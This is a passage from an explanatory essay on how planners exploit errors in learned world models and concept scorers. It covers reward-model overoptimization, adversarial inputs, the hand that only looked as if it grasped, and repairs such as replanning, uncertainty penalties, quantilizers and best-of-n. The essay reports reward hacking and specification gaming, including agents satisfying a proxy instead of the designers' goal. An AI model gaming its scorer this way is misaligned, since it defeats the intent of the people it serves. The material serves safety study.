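
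With a fixed tolerance, making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about tenfold, whereas with a proportional tolerance the horizon grows almost as fast as the accuracy.

The planner's real loss can exceed ε even within a safe horizon. The model might rate the worse policy only slightly higher than the better one, which wouldn't count as an ε-reversal, while the real difference is larger than ε. The same limit on errors does keep the loss to at most 2ε.

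In most worlds the formula is too pessimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested two exploitable models of a world with three situations, at an effective horizon of ten. The largest reversals were worth 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allowed for 8.79 and 8.52. A bigger practical problem is that δ is the worst error anywhere, including in untested situations. A model that completely misses a single rare event has δ = 1 and a safe horizon of 1 + ε, hardly more than one step. Engineers can't rule out such an error by checking the model against recorded data.

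### Which prediction errors damage plans

A world model's average error is a poor guide to how well it supports planning. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six describe things that matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six describe distractions, such as a coloured light and wandering objects.

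The researchers gave a planner the true rules of this world and added random noise to each predicted step, either to the numbers that matter or mostly to those that don't. The planner looked four steps ahead, took one action, then planned again. It scored predicted situations with a table of their exact values, so its failures came from the predictions, not the scoring.

The planner reached the goal 97% of the time when noise was added only to the distractions, the same as without added noise. It succeeded 37% of the time when the noise was mainly on the relevant numbers, although the total prediction error of the two models differed by only 1%. Small errors in the relevant numbers did not affect success, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square. Once errors were large enough to put the agent in the wrong square, the success rate dropped sharply, and it dropped further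 the more steps the planner looked ahead.

Which errors matter depends on the task. In a second version of the game, the coloured light showed which of two goals was real and which was a deadly trap. A model with noise on the light had worked well in the first game, but its success rate now dropped from 97% to 82%. A model with comparable noise on another distraction stayed at 97%. This complicates retargeting, because errors that were harmless under the old goal may matter under the new one.

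Wang, Fan and Huang propose measuring the error only on the numbers that matter. Across 55 models, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.84 with success, compared with −0.25 for total error (−1 would mean that success always falls as error rises). But the researchers had added noise to 48 of those models. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven models that learned the rules from data. Of those seven, the one with the smallest relevant error reached the goal 4% of the time.

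Another learned model failed because it mispredicted a single event, picking up the key. It was trained on random movement, in which the agent rarely picks up the key, so it never learned that an agent carries the key after reaching it. Its average errors were small, but it predicted that every route through the door would fail, so the agent wandered around the first room and never reached the goal.

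Here the model scored the best plan too low, so the planner chose a worse one, which may have gone roughly as predicted. Engineers who look only for plans that do worse than predicted would miss this kind of misprediction.

### When the model prefers an action that misses

Many recent world models predict a *latent* description of the next image (a compressed list of numbers) rather than the image itself. The planner looks for actions that bring the predicted description close to that of a goal image. The distance between the two descriptions is the plan's cost, so a low cost corresponds to a high score.

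In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked whether the action that the planner scores best is the one that gets closest to the goal. They took recorded actions from four simulated tasks: getting from one room to another, positioning a two-jointed arm, pushing a T-shaped block, and moving a cube with a gripper. They treated the recorded result of each action as the goal, then changed the action slightly in whichever direction improved its score.

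The recorded action did reach this goal. Yet in all four tasks, the researchers found many moves for which the model gave the nudged action a lower cost. They carried out 1,000 such actions for each model, task and nudge size. On average, the actions missed the recorded result, and larger nudges missed by more. The prediction was at fault, because a perfect prediction would have given the recorded action a cost of zero, which no other action could beat.

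The test is slightly biased against the models, because any imperfect prediction leaves room for some nudge to improve the match, while in these simulators no other action can do better than the recorded one. It is therefore unsurprising that the researchers found such nudges. Their evidence that this affects planning comes from a change to the training. For each recorded action, they searched for a lower-cost nudged action, and they penalized the model if the nudged actions in a batch had lower costs on average than the recorded ones.

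The penalty raised average success for both world models in every task, but usually by only a few percentage points. One model's success rate rose from 67% to 72% with the arm and from 81% to 83% with the block. The largest gain, from 82% to 96%, came in a strict version of the two-room task. The researchers tuned the new penalty separately for each task, and they reran the planner five times for each trained model but didn't retrain the models, so some of the smaller gains could be luck.

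### Shorter plans and frequent replanning

The simplest repair is to rely on the model for fewer steps. Wang, Gao and colleagues had their planners execute each plan in full without using feedback along the way. With 25-step plans, one unrepaired model succeeded 77% of the time with the T-shaped block and 90% in the ordinary two-room task. With 50-step plans, these rates fell to 19% and 56%. Compounding error probably explains much of the drop, but the goals were also further away, which may have contributed.

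A planner can pursue a distant goal without relying on a long forecast by carrying out the first part of a plan, observing the result, and planning again. In one navigation task, Parthasarathy and colleagues found that replanning raised an unmodified model's success rate from 10% to 80%. Replanning takes more computation because the planner has to search repeatedly.

Replanning also depends on the planner being able to recover from its mistakes. A robot can go back after a wrong turn, but it can't restore the hill if the first step of its plan was to blast the hill open.

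Shortening the horizon itself has a different drawback. A planner that looks one week ahead will never start a mine that pays off after a year, unless it has some measure of how valuable a half-built mine is. In the grid world, the exact table of values provided this. A realistic planner would have to learn to estimate such values, and its search could then exploit errors in the estimates.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

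A planner could keep its long horizon and avoid plans whose results the model can't predict with confidence. Engineers might train several world models on the same data and lower a plan's score when the models' predictions disagree. Suppose the hill's average score is 9 with a spread of 4, and the dealer's is 6 with a spread of 0.5. If the planner subtracts the spread from the average, the hill scores 5 and the dealer 5.5, so it chooses the dealer.

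MOReL, a method Kidambi and colleagues published in 2020, is stricter. If a step is too uncertain, the planner treats it as leading to a state it cannot leave. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that MOReL has strong guarantees on how far its policy can fall short of the best one, although its designers never formally defined the exploitation it protects against. A related approach, robust planning, tests each plan against a range of plausible models and picks the one whose worst result is best.

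All of these methods need the uncertainty estimate to be high where the forecast is wrong. Models that learned from the same riverbeds may all make the same mistake about the hill. If they all predict about 9, with a spread of only 0.5, the penalty is too small to stop the planner from digging. A wide search would tend to find such cases. *World Models* had already noted that uncertainty estimates reduce exploitation but don't fully solve it.

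The other drawback is that a planner that always avoids uncertain ground will never find out whether there really are diamonds under the hill. Some learning methods do the opposite and send the agent towards whatever it can't yet predict, so that the model improves. That makes sense when mistakes do little harm.

### Retraining on the plans that fooled the model

Engineers can also use the planner to find the model's errors and then correct them. Parthasarathy and colleagues tried two versions of this on an existing model that predicts latent descriptions of images.

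In the first version, the planner makes a plan, a simulator carries it out, and the model trains on what really happened. Repeating this gradually extends the training data to the situations the planner tends to reach. The method requires a reliable simulator or a real environment in which failed plans do little damage.

The second version needs no simulator. It takes recorded moves, changes the situation and action slightly in whichever way most increases the model's prediction error, and trains the model to still predict the original result. This smooths the scores the planner searches, leaving fewer misleading dips and bumps. But it also teaches the model something slightly false, because a slightly different action usually has a slightly different result. If the model learned this too strongly, its predictions would change too little when the action changed.

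The table gives success rates for a planner that starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most improves the predicted result. The three tasks are pushing a block, moving through a maze, and getting past a wall.

| Training | Replans? | Block | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 54% | 24% | 10% |
| Original model | Yes | 76% | 68% | 80% |
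| Retrained on the planner's own plans | No | 52% | 14% | 18% |
| Retrained on the planner's own plans | Yes | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Retrained on adversarial changes | No | 82% | 70% | 34% |
| Retrained on adversarial changes | Yes | 92% | 94% | 94% |

Adversarial retraining clearly helps this planner, but training on its own plans improves the maze result only when the planner also replans, and makes the result worse otherwise.

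The results are less encouraging for a second planner, which samples many plans and concentrates on the best. Without replanning, its success rate in the maze fell from 90% to 62% after the model was trained on the first planner's plans, and adversarial retraining cut its success rate in the wall task from 74% to 30%. With replanning, the second planner did at least as well as before in every task. Retraining that suits one search method can evidently leave, or even create, model errors that affect another. Parthasarathy and colleagues also report that adversarial retraining lets the first planner match or beat the second in about a tenth of the computing time.

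Wang, Gao and colleagues retrained models in a more targeted way. They started with models trained on 5% of the usual data and carried out the nudged actions that the models wrongly rated as good. Adding the real results to the training data improved planning more than adding the results of equally large random nudges. This also needs a simulator, but each trial tests an action the model has probably mispredicted.

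Retraining on the planner's own choices can reveal that the model overrates a plan, because the planner tries that plan. But the planner never tries a plan the model underrates, so that error goes uncorrected. The grid-world agent that predicted no benefit from going through the door would mostly generate more data about the first room. It would need some exploration, or examples from somebody else, to learn what the key does.

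### Why a planner might choose these repairs itself

Engineers may not have to impose all of this from outside, because better predictions help a planner achieve its goals if it scores plans by their predicted effect on the world.

Suppose the diamond planner can buy stones from the dealer for a net gain of 2, or dig under the hill at a cost of 4. Its model predicts a 50% chance that the hill holds diamonds worth 10, so digging gains 5 − 4 = 1 on average, and the dealer looks better. The planner could also survey the hill first for 0.5. If there are diamonds, it digs and gains 6. If there aren't, it goes to the dealer and gains 2. That averages 4, or 3.5 after paying for the survey, so the planner surveys first and improves its forecast. It does this even if its "diamond" concept doesn't respond to accuracy, as long as the concept scores diamonds higher than clay.

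The same reasoning could favour retraining the world model, running a simulator or asking a geologist. It doesn't apply to every system. The Doom agent's training rewarded only survival in the imagined game, so a more accurate model would only have stopped its best tricks from working. A planner has a reason to correct its model only if its score depends on what it expects to happen in the world and its options include finding out more.

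The world model also has to represent the possibility that it is wrong. If the model were certain that the hill contained diamonds, digging would look worth 6 and surveying first only 5.5. The planner would skip the survey and dig up clay.

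## When the concept misclassifies a correctly predicted outcome

A planner that predicts every outcome correctly would never dig up clay by mistake, but it could still fill the safe with look-alike stones. If M(a) always equals T(a), the misprediction term is zero and, leaving self-steering aside, the whole excess is the misclassification term, c(T(a)) − V(T(a)).

### Why a search finds a concept's weak spots

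Suppose the "diamond" concept formed from pictures and descriptions of ordinary gems. In those examples, sparkle, hardness and chemical make-up nearly always occur together. A concept that relies on any mixture of these cues sorts the examples about equally well, so training does little to pick out the mixture the designers intend. Only unusual cases have some of the cues without the others.

A planner can raise its concept score by creating unusual cases. Suppose the score is the average of sparkle and hardness, and a fine diamond measures 10 on both. The workshop finds a way to make coated glass with a sparkle of 30 and a hardness of 4. The glass scores 17, higher than any real diamond, because real diamonds don't get much beyond 10 on either measure. A linear probe has the same weakness, since w·g keeps rising as the activations move further along w, even far beyond anything in the examples.

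Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe a similar problem with answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a learned scorer may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. They had seen optimized language models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

A concept can also be right almost everywhere and still have errors that a search can find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial inputs, describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3 and sat in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million random test points. But its boundary between the spheres was a distorted ellipsoid that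 lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one along most of its axes. So the network would misclassify some points on the spheres, although random testing had not hit any.

High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the top-scoring plan is good. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a scorer can be arbitrarily accurate on average and still give the worst available option the highest score. For example, suppose 10,000 outcomes have true values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a concept scores all of them perfectly except the one worth 0, which it scores 11. The scores account for more than 99.8% of the variation in value, but the planner picks the outcome worth 0.

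A wide search makes a scorer's rare errors common among its choices, as happened with the one-in-a-thousand glitches earlier. In experiments with 432 learned scorers, Ma and Zhao found that a standard measure of accuracy sometimes had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the value lost by trusting the scorer's choices. When they let each scorer choose from random pools and then checked its choices, the resulting measure had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 with that loss, depending on the number of checks.

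### Whose mistake is it?

The designers reject the look-alike stones. But if the planner's only goal is a strong response from the "diamond" concept, the stones meet that goal.

A planner that might mispredict and dig up clay will pay for a survey, because the survey can lead it to a plan with a higher score. But suppose the planner's concept misclassifies look-alikes as diamonds, so that both score 10. Look-alikes cost 1 to make in a workshop, and real diamonds cost 8 to buy from a dealer, so the planner expects a net gain of 9 from the workshop and 2 from the dealer. A jeweller could tell it that the workshop's stones are fakes, but it has no reason to pay for that opinion because the expected gain would still be 9.

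If the planner's concept were something like "stones the designers would accept as diamonds", a jeweller's report would affect the score, so the planner would have a reason to get one. But this concept can misclassify too, for example by counting any stone that passes the jeweller's inspection, even a fake. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball, without grasping it.

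Designers also don't always have a settled standard. They may never have thought about laboratory-grown diamonds, and they may disagree once they do. People might also disagree about whether a novel enough outcome counts as human flourishing, or their verdict might depend on how someone describes it. V then has no definite value, and it's unclear whether the concept misclassifies the outcome. The argument depends only on the many cases where the designers would agree that something has gone wrong.

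### The wrong concept, or the right one at its limits

Engineers might connect the planner to "expensive stone" when they meant to connect it to "diamond". The planner would then bring home rubies, even if it compared only a handful of plans. Neth's score that counts happiness and ignores beauty has the same kind of fault. Engineers have a fair chance of catching such a fault because the concept gives wrong answers about ordinary things they can easily test it on, such as a ruby.

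A concept that misclassifies only unusual outcomes passes tests like that. It also works well when the planner chooses among only a few plans, because the best of ten is probably still an ordinary one. It starts to fail when the search is wide enough to reach outcomes that neither the training examples nor the tests covered, so a successful trial with a weak planner is poor evidence that a stronger one will succeed.

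There isn't always a clear line between a planner that learned the wrong concept and one that learned a slightly faulty version of the right one. "Diamond" and "clear, hard, sparkling stone" may agree on every example the engineers have, and until somebody makes a look-alike, the distinction is mostly a matter of description. Engineers can add look-alikes to their tests, but only the kinds they have thought of.

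### Images that maximize a unit

Researchers can use image classifiers to study a learned scorer without any forecasting, because the pixels are the whole outcome and the network takes all of them as input.

In *feature visualization*, researchers choose one unit or class in a network and search for an image that activates it as strongly as possible. They usually start with random noise, work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, change all the pixels to increase it, and repeat. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, shows an image produced this way for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early classifier. The network labels the image a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. If the search starts from a photograph of a school bus, it can end with an image that looks almost the same to people but that the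 network labels an ostrich.

Researchers can get better pictures by making the search favour natural-looking images, but Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that current methods still often produce unrecognizable images full of repetitive patterns. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that in Inception-V1, another classifier, images made to maximize a class score get their high scores while being processed differently from real photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the network's layers, their activations differed from those of the real photographs about as much as the activations from photographs of unrelated things did.

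Maximization doesn't always produce nonsense images. In *adversarial training*, researchers alter the training images to mislead a classifier and train it to give the correct label anyway. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) compares networks trained this way with ordinary ones. In ordinary networks, images that strongly activated a feature were easy to find, but they tended to look meaningless and often resembled the image the search had started from. The same search on robustly trained networks produced features that people could easily recognize. *Feature Purification* (2020) offers a theoretical explanation in which ordinary training leaves dense mixtures of features in the network that look meaningless to people, and adversarial training removes them.

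So the result depends heavily on what the network has learned, not just on how hard anyone searches. But being recognizable is a low standard, since an image crammed with dogs' snouts meets it and would still disappoint someone who wanted a picture of a dog.

### Designs optimized against a learned scorer

When real tests are too expensive or dangerous, engineers can train a network on past experiments to predict how well a design will do, then search for designs that the network scores highly. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reports results for this approach on seven tasks. In the simplest method, the search repeatedly changes a design in the direction that most increases the predicted score. The table gives the evaluator's score for the best of 128 designs from each search, averaged over eight trials,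 with the standard deviation.

| Task | Best design in the data | Best design from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Body of a four-legged "ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.293 ± 0.023 |
| Body of a "D'Kitty" robot | 0.884 | 0.874 ± 0.022 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 1.035 ± 0.482 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 ± 0.024 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 ± 0.001 |
| DNA that binds a certain protein | 0.439 | 0.977 ± 0.025 |
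| DNA that increases protein production | 0.593 | 0.695 ± 0.013 |

In the ant task, the search had good designs to learn from but found one only about half as good. It beat the best known design in five of the seven tasks, although for the hopping robot the difference is much smaller than the spread between trials. Taking the best of 128 designs also makes the method look better than it is, because the other 127 can be terrible.

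Some of the successes deserve less weight than the ant failure. For the superconductor, the fluorescent protein and the protein-production DNA, the evaluator is itself a learned model, so nobody has checked the designs against reality. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) drops the superconductor and hopping tasks because earlier studies had found their evaluators inaccurate and noisy. The protein-binding DNA has an exact evaluator, but the sequences are only eight letters long. That allows only 65,536 sequences, which probably limits how far the search can get from familiar ones.

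In *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the same kind of search found good sequences even though the learned scorer's predictions kept rising further above the evaluator's. The researchers had expected bad sequences. They suspect that the natural distribution of such sequences or the way they split their data contributed to the result, but they leave the question open.

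In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had optimizers and AI agents design aircraft wings, mostly using a fast learned scorer, and then tested the designs in a detailed airflow simulation. The scorer had been trained only on wings for which the simulation had worked. It often gave high scores to wings for which the simulation was unreliable, and 4,009 of the 6,629 simulation requests returned no score. Almost all the wings from the original data passed the first stage of the simulation, so the new designs' unusual shapes seem to have caused the failures. Yang and colleagues point out that a failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing couldn't fly.

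They also trained classifiers to predict which wings would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 on held-out wings from the original data and 0.41 to 0.75 on wings that the optimizers proposed. A classifier trained on ordinary designs can evidently stop giving useful warnings on optimized designs, where they are needed.

These experiments don't isolate misclassification. A scorer given the lengths of a robot's legs has to predict how the robot will walk as well as judge how good that walk is, so its failure on the ant could come from a bad prediction. A planner with a perfect world model would instead give its concept a full description of the walk.

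### Reward models and the curve that turns down

A reward model can read a whole answer before scoring it, so it more closely matches a concept that sees the outcome. To measure what happens when a search optimizes against a reward model, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

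They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes so that its answers get higher proxy scores. The researchers measured how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, these formulas fit the gold score R:

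Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the early improvement and β the later decline, and both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with the number of answers, n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1 with about 150 answers, fall to 0.66 with 60,000, and return to zero with about 24 million.

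Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less. More training data also helped once the proxies had at least about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. The gold scores of a model with 6 billion parameters and one with 1.2 billion peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the researchers compared only these two sizes.

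Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normal errors like those in the thousand-plan example can't explain the decline. They mainly suspect that optimization moves the answers outside the range the proxy learned from, which would be misclassification at the extremes, but they didn't test this separately. Heavy-tailed errors, or errors that depend on the value, could also cause the decline.

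This experiment differs from real use. The gold model is not a person, and the proxies share its general design, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The measured drop also leaves out any difference between the gold model's judgement and what people want.

Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement-learning formula fits their results well when GPT-4's verdicts are the gold standard, but a quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that researchers have shown this rise and fall to be inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. Retraining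 the reward model as the answers change reduces the problem, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the benefit levels off after about three rounds and that retraining never eliminates the problem.

### How much search a given amount of data can support

The original experiments found no simple rule for the effect of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence the search may use.

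To see where the M part comes from, suppose the answers have independent, normally distributed values. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about the rest, so the scorer can only estimate their values as average. It can at most identify the highest-valued of the 2M compared answers, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only as the square root of log n. A wider search can't improve on this, because it only adds answers that the comparisons don't cover.

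They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the gold model's choices had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when noise had reversed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fit almost exactly as well.

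Under the rule, more data increases the gain only slowly. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. K should grow in step with log M, and for best-of-n K is roughly log n − 1, so ten times the data supports a search through about ten times as many answers. The theory covers the height of the peak but not how steeply the true value falls when a planner searches past it.

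### Would a natural abstraction resist the search?

Wentworth's retargeting proposal relies on the idea that different minds learning from the same world arrive at much the same concepts. An oddity from one network's training shouldn't turn up in a network with a different history, so the concepts they share ought to follow real divisions in the world. If "diamond" is such a concept, a search might find few cases that it misclassifies.

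*Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that an adversarial image that fools one classifier often fools others, which may even give it the same wrong label. This counts against the hope that adversarial inputs exploit accidents of training, because an image that did so should rarely fool a second classifier.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won 97% of its games, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same strategy also worked against two other very strong Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, so all three shared a weakness.

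Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial images exploit patterns that do help to predict the label, but are so faint that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse them. To show this, they altered images so that a classifier would mislabel them, then trained a new network on those images with the wrong labels, such as a bird labelled as a bicycle. The new network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It must have learned from the faint patterns, which must also help to predict the label in ordinary photographs.

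If they are right, networks agree with one another because they have found the same real regularities, much as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But people don't use these regularities to decide what a bird is. Several AI systems might all learn to recognize diamonds by a subtle pattern in how the stones scatter light, and all accept the same fake. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that they share the designers' concept. Gilmer's spheres complicate this explanation a little, because the errors there came from an imprecise boundary, not from faint patterns.

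Better evidence for the hope comes from robustly trained classifiers. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo searched for small changes to photographs that would alter such a network's label. The changes measured up to 30 on a scale where two typical photographs differ by about 130. People who saw the altered images for a fraction of a second tended to change their judgement along with the network, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect. The network's boundaries between kinds of animal seem to have moved much closer to human ones. The result also suggests that people's concepts have weak spots too.

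Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in 2018 about how far this can go. Yudkowsky expected learned concepts to keep some strange errors that a powerful intelligence could find, however much computing power went into training. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work given a large enough network and enough data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats the animal images as evidence for Christiano's view, though not decisive evidence. The essay also grants that modern image generators include nostrils when they draw faces, so learning from data clearly captures details that a programmer might leave out. But drawing an ordinary face is a much easier test of a learned concept than an enormous search for the most face-like thing possible.

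A defender of natural abstractions could reasonably object that a network trained only to sort photographs never had the concept "bird". A fairer test would take a broad concept that several large models share, search hard for situations that activate it in one model, and check whether the other models and a panel of people agree that the concept applies.

### From these experiments to a planner's own concept

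An image search can set every pixel freely, but a planner can only bring about outcomes that some sequence of actions would produce. Many of the strangest inputs to its concept may be impossible for it to produce. This could protect a planner that has only a few ordinary options. A planner with many tools has less protection, because a wider range of possible outcomes is more likely to include bad ones that score well.

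The way a planner searches also affects which experiment is most relevant. If it samples fairly ordinary plans from a generator and picks the highest-scoring one, it resembles best-of-n, where the damage built up slowly. A planner that repeatedly adjusts one plan to raise its score is more like feature visualization or the ant designs, and can reach unfamiliar plans much faster.

The comparison is also limited because CaffeNet and Inception-V1 are small, old networks, and a concept inside a far more capable system may well be more accurate. Gao's larger proxies did hold up better under optimization. But KataGo had exploitable faults despite its skill at Go, so engineers can't assume that a capable system's concepts have none.

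On the other hand, a planner's access to its own concept may make the concept easier to exploit. According to the FAR.AI essay, exploiting a model gets easier with more computing power and more knowledge of the model's internals. A planner applies its own concept to every plan it considers, and might be able to calculate how each change to a plan would affect the concept's evaluation. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

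The numbers themselves shouldn't be applied elsewhere, because α and β are specific to particular reward models. The experiments could locate the peak only because a gold model scored every answer. With a concept like human flourishing, engineers would see the concept score keep rising, with no second curve showing when the real value had started to fall.

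## Repairs for a concept that fails under search

Engineers who can't tell how much search would maximize the real value can still search less than their computers allow, and hope to stop before that point.

### Picking at random from the best plans

A *quantilizer* is a planner that limits how hard it optimizes by a fixed amount. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized in *New paper* (2015). The designers choose a base distribution of plans, such as everything a person might do in the planner's place, weighted by how likely the person is to do it. The quantilizer ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their weights. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer over plans the person might choose.

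Let D(p) be the probability of plan p in the base distribution, and Q(p) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Discarding everything below the top fraction q, then rescaling what is left so that the probabilities add up to 1, multiplies a surviving plan's probability by 1/q. So Q(p) is never more than D(p)/q. If h(p) is the harm in plan p that the score leaves out, and h is never negative, then

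Σ Q(p)h(p) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(p)h(p).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or what is wrong with the concept.

Suppose one ordinary plan in 100,000 sets up a workshop that passes off coated glass as diamonds, which does $1 million of damage, and no other plan does any hidden harm. An ordinary plan does $10 of harm on average. A 0.01-quantilizer picks the workshop plan at most once in 1,000 decisions, so its expected harm is at most $1,000 per decision. If that plan has the highest score, a maximizer picks it every time and does $1 million of harm with each decision.

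A quantilizer gets a lower score than a maximizer. In the earlier example with normal errors, the best of 1,000 plans was worth 2.65 on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer's choice would be worth about 2.2. With the one-in-a-thousand glitches added, the maximizer's average falls to about 1.1 and the quantilizer's only to about 2.0. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing gets a higher expected score under the same limit on harm.

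The designers still have to choose q, and a small q can offer no protection at all. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a language model with three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | Real quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad but overrated | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

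A 0.01-quantilizer would always give the bad answer, because that answer fills the whole top 1%. A 0.5-quantilizer would give the bad answer 4% of the time and the good answer otherwise, for an average quality of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the unmodified model. So q needs to be well above the frequency of overrated plans, and the designers usually don't know that frequency.

### When the guarantee is worth little

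A limit of 100 times the ordinary harm is only reassuring if the ordinary harm is tiny. MIRI acknowledges that a quantilizer depends heavily on the base distribution and that it does badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

Quantilization also does badly in repeated decisions. If a disaster takes three particular steps in a row, and the planner quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01, the sequence could become up to 100³, or a million, times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole sequence would limit the factor to 100, but then the designers need a base distribution over whole sequences.

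The proof also requires h to be non-negative. In his forum post *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey considers scores that leave out benefits as well as harms. People may do something useful that nobody thought to include in the score, and a quantilizer could stop doing it. If the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either imitation or maximization has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

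*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each scored by a deliberately poor measure of the goal. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned forwards and fell over. The quantilizers instead learned to imitate the highest-scoring attempts out of 3,835 in which people had controlled the robot.

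The quantilizers outperformed the maximizers in all three tasks, but did not consistently outperform plain imitation of all the human attempts. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but larger values of q hardly helped. In the other two tasks (a car in a valley and a pinball game), the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. In practice, a quantilizer has to learn from a limited number of examples, and discarding most of them may hurt its performance more than selecting the high-scoring ones helps.

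### Scoring only what a generator produces

Engineers can train a network to generate plausible plans instead of writing down a base distribution, then draw n plans and pick the one with the highest concept score. This is the best-of-n method from the reward-model experiments. The hidden harm in the chosen plan can't exceed the total across all n plans, so on average it is at most n times the harm in a single generated plan. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on average hidden harm as a 0.01-quantilizer.

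In an online discussion of whether a planner's concept has to withstand a hard search, one commenter used a face classifier as an example. A search that adjusts every pixel to raise the classifier's score will find nonsense. The commenter bet that if someone instead drew 10,000 images from a network that generates realistic faces and kept the five with the highest scores, all five would still be faces, because the generator turns almost any random input into a natural-looking picture. A planner that scores only the suggestions of a good plan generator would likewise stay among situations where its concept is fairly accurate.

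The commenter's opponent thought that a capable generator would suggest bad plans too. An agent that can think of opening a printing shop to make money can also think of printing counterfeit money. Each step of such a plan is familiar. The diamond planner's glass workshop would likewise look like many honest workshops until somebody tested the stones.

A participant in a related discussion objected that the method works by trading quality for typicality. That is fine for faces, but people want powerful planners for things nobody has done before, and many of the best futures would look strange today. He predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to produce good faces, however well a classifier guided it. The reply was that engineers can retrain the generator on its own results, so it gradually learns to suggest new things.

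Retraining answers the objection about novelty, but each round weakens the guarantee. After four rounds of training the generator to imitate the winners of a best-of-10 contest, a harmful plan could be up to 10⁴ times as common as it was at the start.

### What best-of-n does in practice

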